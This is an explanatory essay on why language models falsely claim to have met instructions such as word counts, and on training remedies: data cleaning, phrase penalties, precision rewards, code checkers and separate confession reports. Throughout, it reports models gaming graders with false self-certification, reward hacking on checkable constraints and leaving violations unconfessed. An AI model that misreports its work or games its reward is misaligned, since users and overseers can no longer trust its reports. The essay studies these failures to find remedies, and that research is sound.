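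Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version that resembles a missed word count. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

By the same reasoning, a model that has written 187 words and can't reach 200 should tell the user it fell short. If it hasn't counted, it can give an estimate or leave the number out. OpenAI doesn't say its models already do this, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company's statement that current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

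## Can training remove false announcements and keep true ones?

Training a model never to mention word counts would stop it from writing "Word count: 200" under a 187-word text, but also under a text that does have 200 words. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring both the share of false announcements it removes and the share of true ones it keeps.

Take 100 invented replies that all announce success, 50 of them rightly:

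| Remedy | False announcements left | True announcements left | False ones removed | True ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| Ban on announcements | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Dropping half at random | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| A check that is right 80% of the time | 10 | 40 | 80% | 80% |

In the first three rows, the two percentages add up to 100%, as they will for any remedy that ignores the text. A total above 100% means the remedy uses some information about whether the reply complies.

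The percentages don't depend on how many replies have the right length, but the share of announcements that are true does. If only 10 of the 100 replies had the right length, the same check would leave 8 true announcements and 18 false ones, so users would still be right to distrust them.

Training can also change how often the model writes the requested number of words. A model that gets better at writing 200 words will make fewer false announcements even if it still announces success every time. Researchers therefore have to compare how often it announces success when the count is right and when it is wrong, both before and after training.

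None of the studies of these remedies reports what share of true announcements the remedy kept. Some count announcements without checking whether they are true, and others only give examples.

### When does it pay to announce?

Suppose a true announcement earns a, a false one costs b, and silence earns nothing. If an announcement has probability p of being true, its average payoff is

p × a − (1 − p) × b

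This is above zero when

p > b / (a + b)

If the penalty for a false announcement equals the reward for a true one, announcing increases expected reward when the chance of being right is above 50%. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 80%, and at nineteen times it is 95%. The model doesn't have to calculate this, because reinforcement learning makes behavior that gets more reward more common.

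If the grader can't tell true claims from false ones, both earn a, and announcing always pays.

A threshold can help separate true announcements from false ones only if the model has some information about its own text. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being right on 50 replies and a 20% chance on the other 50, and can tell which are which. With a threshold of 50%, it will announce success on the first 50, making 40 true claims and 10 false ones, as in the last row of the table. A model that can't tell them apart has a 50% chance on every reply, so it does best by announcing every time or never.

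A penalty can also be too large. At a threshold of 95%, the better-informed model would make no claim about length in any of the 100 replies, which would remove the 40 true claims along with the 10 false ones.

Graders' mistakes change the threshold. If a and b are both 1 and the grader catches only half of the false claims, a false claim earns an average reward of zero. Announcing then raises the expected reward whenever there is any chance of being right. A bigger penalty can make up for this, but it also punishes true claims more heavily when the grader mistakes them for false ones.

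*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) suggests that this second mistake could be common. Language models had to judge from a verified record whether a reporter was honest. In the simplest situation, Qwen 72B caught every liar but cleared only 61.7% of the honest reporters. In another, it caught every liar but cleared only 41.8%.

If a grader made mistakes at the first of these rates and penalized every claim it didn't clear, then with a and b both set to 1, a true announcement would score 0.617 − 0.383 = 0.234 on average and a false one would always score −1. The threshold would rise from 50% to 81%. At the second rate, a true announcement would lose 0.164 on average, so a model would do best to make no announcement even when it was certain. The study used a task other than counting words, but the calculation applies to any grader that catches false claims more reliably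 than it clears true ones.

### Cleaning the examples

Developers could start by editing the sample replies used for fine-tuning. Deleting every announcement would work like a ban. If they deleted only the samples with false announcements, the remaining announcements would all be true, but the model could still learn to produce them by copying the number from the request.

Keeping the samples that missed their target and deleting only the false line would be better. Suppose half of the samples have the right length and end with "Word count: 200", and the other half are too short and end without a count. A model that ignores the text can do no better than always give the line a 50% probability, for an average loss of 0.693. With a check that is right 80% of the time, the loss falls to 0.500. Training on these samples therefore rewards the model for using information about length, at least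 when the announcement comes at the end. Replacing the false line with the real count would be better still, because the user would learn, for example, that the text has 187 words.

No study has tested whether training can remove false announcements and keep true ones. In the nearest experiment, Wang and colleagues filtered training examples by score. A teacher model wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 medical prompts, and Qwen3-32B scored them. The researchers then fine-tuned student models on the four best answers to each prompt, the four worst, or four chosen at random, and repeated each version three times. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the students fine-tuned on the best answers and those fine-tuned on the worst had similar average scores.

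So choosing examples by a judge's score made little lasting difference there. It could even make false announcements more common, because the same judge gave full marks to the science answer that claimed to be 7,000 words long.

Training on clean examples also can't protect a model from later learning false announcements from a bad grader. In Liu and Wang's experiment, a chat model that had rarely claimed compliance learned to claim it when trained with a judge that only read its responses.

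### Penalizing the phrase

*AdvancedIF*, the study in which a model learned to write "all instructions are followed", tried to fix this by adding a criterion to every rubric that requires the reply to be "clean" and free of "very verbose self-evaluation". A second new criterion requires the reply to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

The researchers write that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the self-praise or overlong replies came back when they removed the criteria. They base this on reading replies and give no counts. The whole method, which included a better judge, raised the model's score on their own benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1, so the model lost the habit without getting worse at following instructions.

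But the penalty probably reduced rewards for true announcements more than for false ones. A reply earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a reply that followed all the user's instructions but praised itself at length earned 0 instead of 1. A reply that the judge failed on another criterion earned 0 with or without the praise. The penalty did remove the reward for fooling the judge, but among replies that the judge graded correctly, only the good ones lost reward. A short "Word count: 200" might not have been penalized at all, since it is hardly verbose.

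The researchers also trained their judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728. They illustrate the effect with two replies to a user who wanted an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. The model trained with the ordinary judge wrote an invitation with 14, added the line "Total of 5 exclamation points used", and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The model trained with the improved judge wrote one clean invitation and made no claim about it.

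That invitation has ten exclamation points. The false announcement is gone, but the reply still breaks the limit and the user gets no warning. Some of the coding agents that Smyth and colleagues tested also did not mention gaps.

Moonshot AI used a broader rule to train its model Kimi K2, which compared pairs of its own replies against several rubrics. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) lists two rules meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question. The other, "Explicit Justification", forbids any sentence or clause that explains why the reply is good or how it fulfilled the request, but allows simple descriptions of the content.

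This rule makes no distinction between true and false claims. It could also have odd effects on word counts:

| Closing line | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "This fully meets your 200-word limit" | Penalized, whether true or false |
| "Word count: 200" | Unclear, since it could pass as a description |
| "This may not be exactly 200 words" | Penalized as a hedge |

The last row comes from a side effect that Moonshot acknowledges. Moonshot's rules also discourage self-assessment, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. If a model can't count well, the third line is the most honest of the three. A rule that removes the third line but keeps the second would make the announcements worse.

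Companies have also banned stock phrases through system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In its published system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from July 2024, Anthropic told the model to avoid openers such as "Certainly!" and "Of course!". Those openers are easy to ban because they give the user no information, but a ban on stated word counts would remove true counts along with false ones.

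A model can also get around a ban on particular words by rewording the claim. Training that penalizes "this meets all your requirements" may not penalize "every detail you asked for is here". Moonshot's rule is better here because it describes the meaning of the forbidden sentence. But a judge has to recognize that meaning, and a keyword search for leftover claims would miss new wordings. Nobody seems to have tracked whether a model rewords its claims after a penalty. There is some evidence that a model can swap one shortcut for another. When the teacher was given a different prompt, the student in *OPD Before RL* learned to write outlines instead of answers.

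### Scoring every sentence

A grader can penalize anything the reply doesn't need, rather than look for self-praise. Ordinary rubrics mostly reward a reply for including things, so padding doesn't lower its score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with strong judges, training on rubrics could make replies more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to correct this with a reward called FORK. A language model splits the reply into units of about one sentence and decides whether each is both necessary and factually correct. The share that pass is the reply's precision. Its recall is the usual rubric score, the weighted share of criteria met. The reward combines the two:

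reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. When β is 1, they matter equally.

Credit for each criterion is divided among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point adds no credit. On medical questions, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% after training on the rubric score alone. The replies were also much shorter.

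Ryu and colleagues didn't test compliance announcements, but the formula gives some idea of what would happen. Suppose a reply has nine good sentences and meets 80% of its rubric, missing only the required length. It could then add a false "This text has 200 words":

| | Precision | Recall | Reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Announcement that the grader finds unnecessary | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
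| Announcement that the grader believes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FORK discourages a false announcement only if the grader detects that it is false. If the grader accepts it as true, the announcement seems correct and necessary because it appears to satisfy a criterion. FORK penalizes a true announcement that the grader finds unnecessary as much as a false one. It may not score some announcements, since it discards greetings, headings and other text that only organizes the reply.

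### Graders that check the text

When code counts the words, a model is no longer rewarded for claiming a false count. In Liu and Wang's experiment, models trained with ReVeR, the judge that can run code, rarely claimed to have complied.

But the claims didn't stop altogether. On the larger of the two tests, Liu and Wang found 20 and 25 of them after reinforcement learning with the two versions of ReVeR, compared with 14 before it. This would be expected if code decides whether the text has 200 words, because the line "Word count: 200" then has no effect on the reward, whether it is true or false, and training doesn't discourage it.

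To penalize false announcements, the code has to check the announcement as well as the text. It could compare the stated number with the real one, then add a to the reward if they match or subtract b if they don't. A 187-word reply that ends with "Word count: 187" would then fail on length but still gain a for stating its count correctly. The value of a has to be small, or the model may learn to write texts of any length and label them correctly.

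Moonshot seems to have tried something close to this when training Kimi K2. It used code to check instructions that code can test, such as length, and a judge to check subtler ones. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says that models might claim to have fulfilled an instruction when they haven't, and that a "hack-check layer" is meant to catch such claims. In principle this is better than the rule against justification, because it targets only false claims. Moonshot doesn't explain how the layer works or how many true claims it flags by mistake.

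Another option is to hide the announcement from the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores criteria with code where possible and otherwise shows the judge only the context that each criterion requires. A judge of tone, for example, doesn't need to see a closing line about word count. Hiding the line keeps it from influencing the judge without penalizing it, so training could leave true announcements in place, along with false ones the model had already learned.

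A judge can also reject any claim that lacks a supporting quotation. Regrading this way roughly halved the score of the model that praised itself in *OPD Before RL*. In a related prompt for GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues listed "unsupported self-certification" as a form of reward hacking and included claims that a reply is long enough among the examples. They also instructed the judge not to let a self-certifying sentence cancel real evidence elsewhere, so a reply loses no points for a true claim next to a real derivation.

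Quotations work well for checking content. If a reply should include five museum artifacts, the judge can quote all five. But no single line can show that a text has 200 words. For properties of the whole reply, the prompt lets the judge omit the quotation, so the judge must again rely on its own reading. Wang and colleagues also used these stricter rules to evaluate models they had already trained, so their results can't show what a model would learn if the rules set its reward.

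### What code-checked rewards can cost

If code is the most reliable way to check a word count, it might seem best to reward only what code can check. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show why this can go wrong. They trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on requests with added constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. They then measured how often the models met new constraints and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well the replies answered the request, from 1 to 10:

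| Training | Constraints met | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF, the researchers' method | 34.64% | 4.59 |

(These are averages over five versions of the models.)

In the middle row, a model that announces success every time would be right 45% of the time instead of 27%, but it would be no better at distinguishing its true announcements from its false ones. Its answers would also be worse. Constraints on words had the largest gains in compliance but also the largest losses in quality, and replies to those requests became much shorter.

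In an extreme case, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model that the researchers tested but did not train, had to answer a question and include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checking code passed this reply, but judges gave it 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint. A closing line saying that the reply included five numbers would have been true.

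CALIF adds a measure of how natural the reply would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. Before training, the original model writes one reply with the constraint and one without. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability that the original model gives to each reply's tokens when it sees only the plain request. Call these L₀ for the reply with the constraint and L₁ for the reply without it. L₀ is usually the lower of the two, and the reward for a new reply then depends on where its own value falls:

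| New reply's value | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below L₀ | Share of constraints met |
| Between L₀ and L₁ | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it met any |
| Above L₁ | 0 |

Replies that neglect the request fall below the lower limit and get no bonus. The upper limit is there because very predictable text isn't necessarily good. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded high probability, the smallest model's replies grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and became repetitive, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

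CALIF kept the quality of the answers but lost more than half of the improvement in meeting constraints. It may also slightly affect announcements, which the researchers didn't examine. If a request doesn't mention length, "Word count: 200" is an unlikely line in the reply, so adding it would slightly lower the reply's average probability. The reply could then lose its bonus, whether or not the count was right. In a long reply, though, one short line would hardly change the average.

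### Rewarding a separate honesty report

All of these remedies put the announcement in the same reply that the grader scores. The confessions that OpenAI tested on the chef's letter separate the announcement from that reply. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty. The report's score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure.

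The incentive differs from the one for ordinary announcements because the model can't stay silent. It has to state either that it complied or that it didn't. Suppose a correct statement earns a and an incorrect one costs b. Claiming success pays better than admitting failure when

p × a − (1 − p) × b > (1 − p) × a − p × b

which simplifies to p > ½. Whatever the sizes of a and b, the model does best by stating what is more likely to be true. This assumes that the grader of the report can recognize the truth. OpenAI argues that the method can work even without correct labels, because a true account with evidence is usually easier to write than an invented one that convinces a judge.

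A report has four possible outcomes, which correspond to the true and false announcements that a remedy keeps or removes:

| The reply | The report | Equivalent for announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | Claims success | True claim kept |
| Complied | Admits failure | True claim lost |
| Didn't comply | Claims success | False claim left |
| Didn't comply | Admits failure | False claim removed |

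OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the third outcome, in which the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess, occurred 4.4% of the time. Going by OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, not only of violations. If the model broke instructions in half of the cases, it left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed, but if it did so in a tenth of them, it left 44% unconfessed. The first figure is probably closer, since the tasks were meant to provoke violations.

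The 4.4% doesn't cover the second outcome, in which the report calls a good reply a failure. A model that confessed to everything would never leave a violation unconfessed, but its reports would be useless. OpenAI counts these false confessions separately, so its study comes closer than any other to measuring how many true claims are lost. But the study covers claims in a report that developers request, not the claims that users read.

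False announcements in the main answers stay as they were. OpenAI writes that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. In the experiment with a weak judge, the main answers got worse at following instructions. A user who saw only the letter would still have read the false "(12)". OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that it used little data and computing power.

A small independent replication used Qwen3-8B, with the same pattern of 12-word and 18-word sentences. The false labels never appeared on their own during training, so the prompt had to tell the model to put a word count after each sentence. A smaller model judged the paragraph, and code checked the confession by counting the words. Over 100 training steps, the confessions became more honest. The labels changed less. In tests of 64 replies each, the model wrote the requested number, whatever the sentence's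 real length, 95% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The share of paragraphs with every sentence the right length rose only from 5% to 10%.

Because code graded the confessions, the replication doesn't test OpenAI's finding that a weak judge is enough. It does suggest that models wrongly claimed success because they hadn't counted the words. When the prompt made them number every word before writing the report, most of the wrong confessions disappeared. The models also stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or a penalty for failed ones. But when the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

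Asking a model for a report without training it to write one may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a record that the model fills in as part of the same output as its answer, and found that the record repeated the prose. A model that has just written "Word count: 200" can easily write 200 again in the record below it.

Training a model to report honestly could also affect its ordinary answers, since both use the same network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to produce the reports. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main reply, so developers can train it to flag possible errors as readily as they like without harming the answers. But because it is off during the reply, it can't remove a false count from the answer. Developers would have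 to add a step that corrects or deletes the count whenever the report contradicts it.
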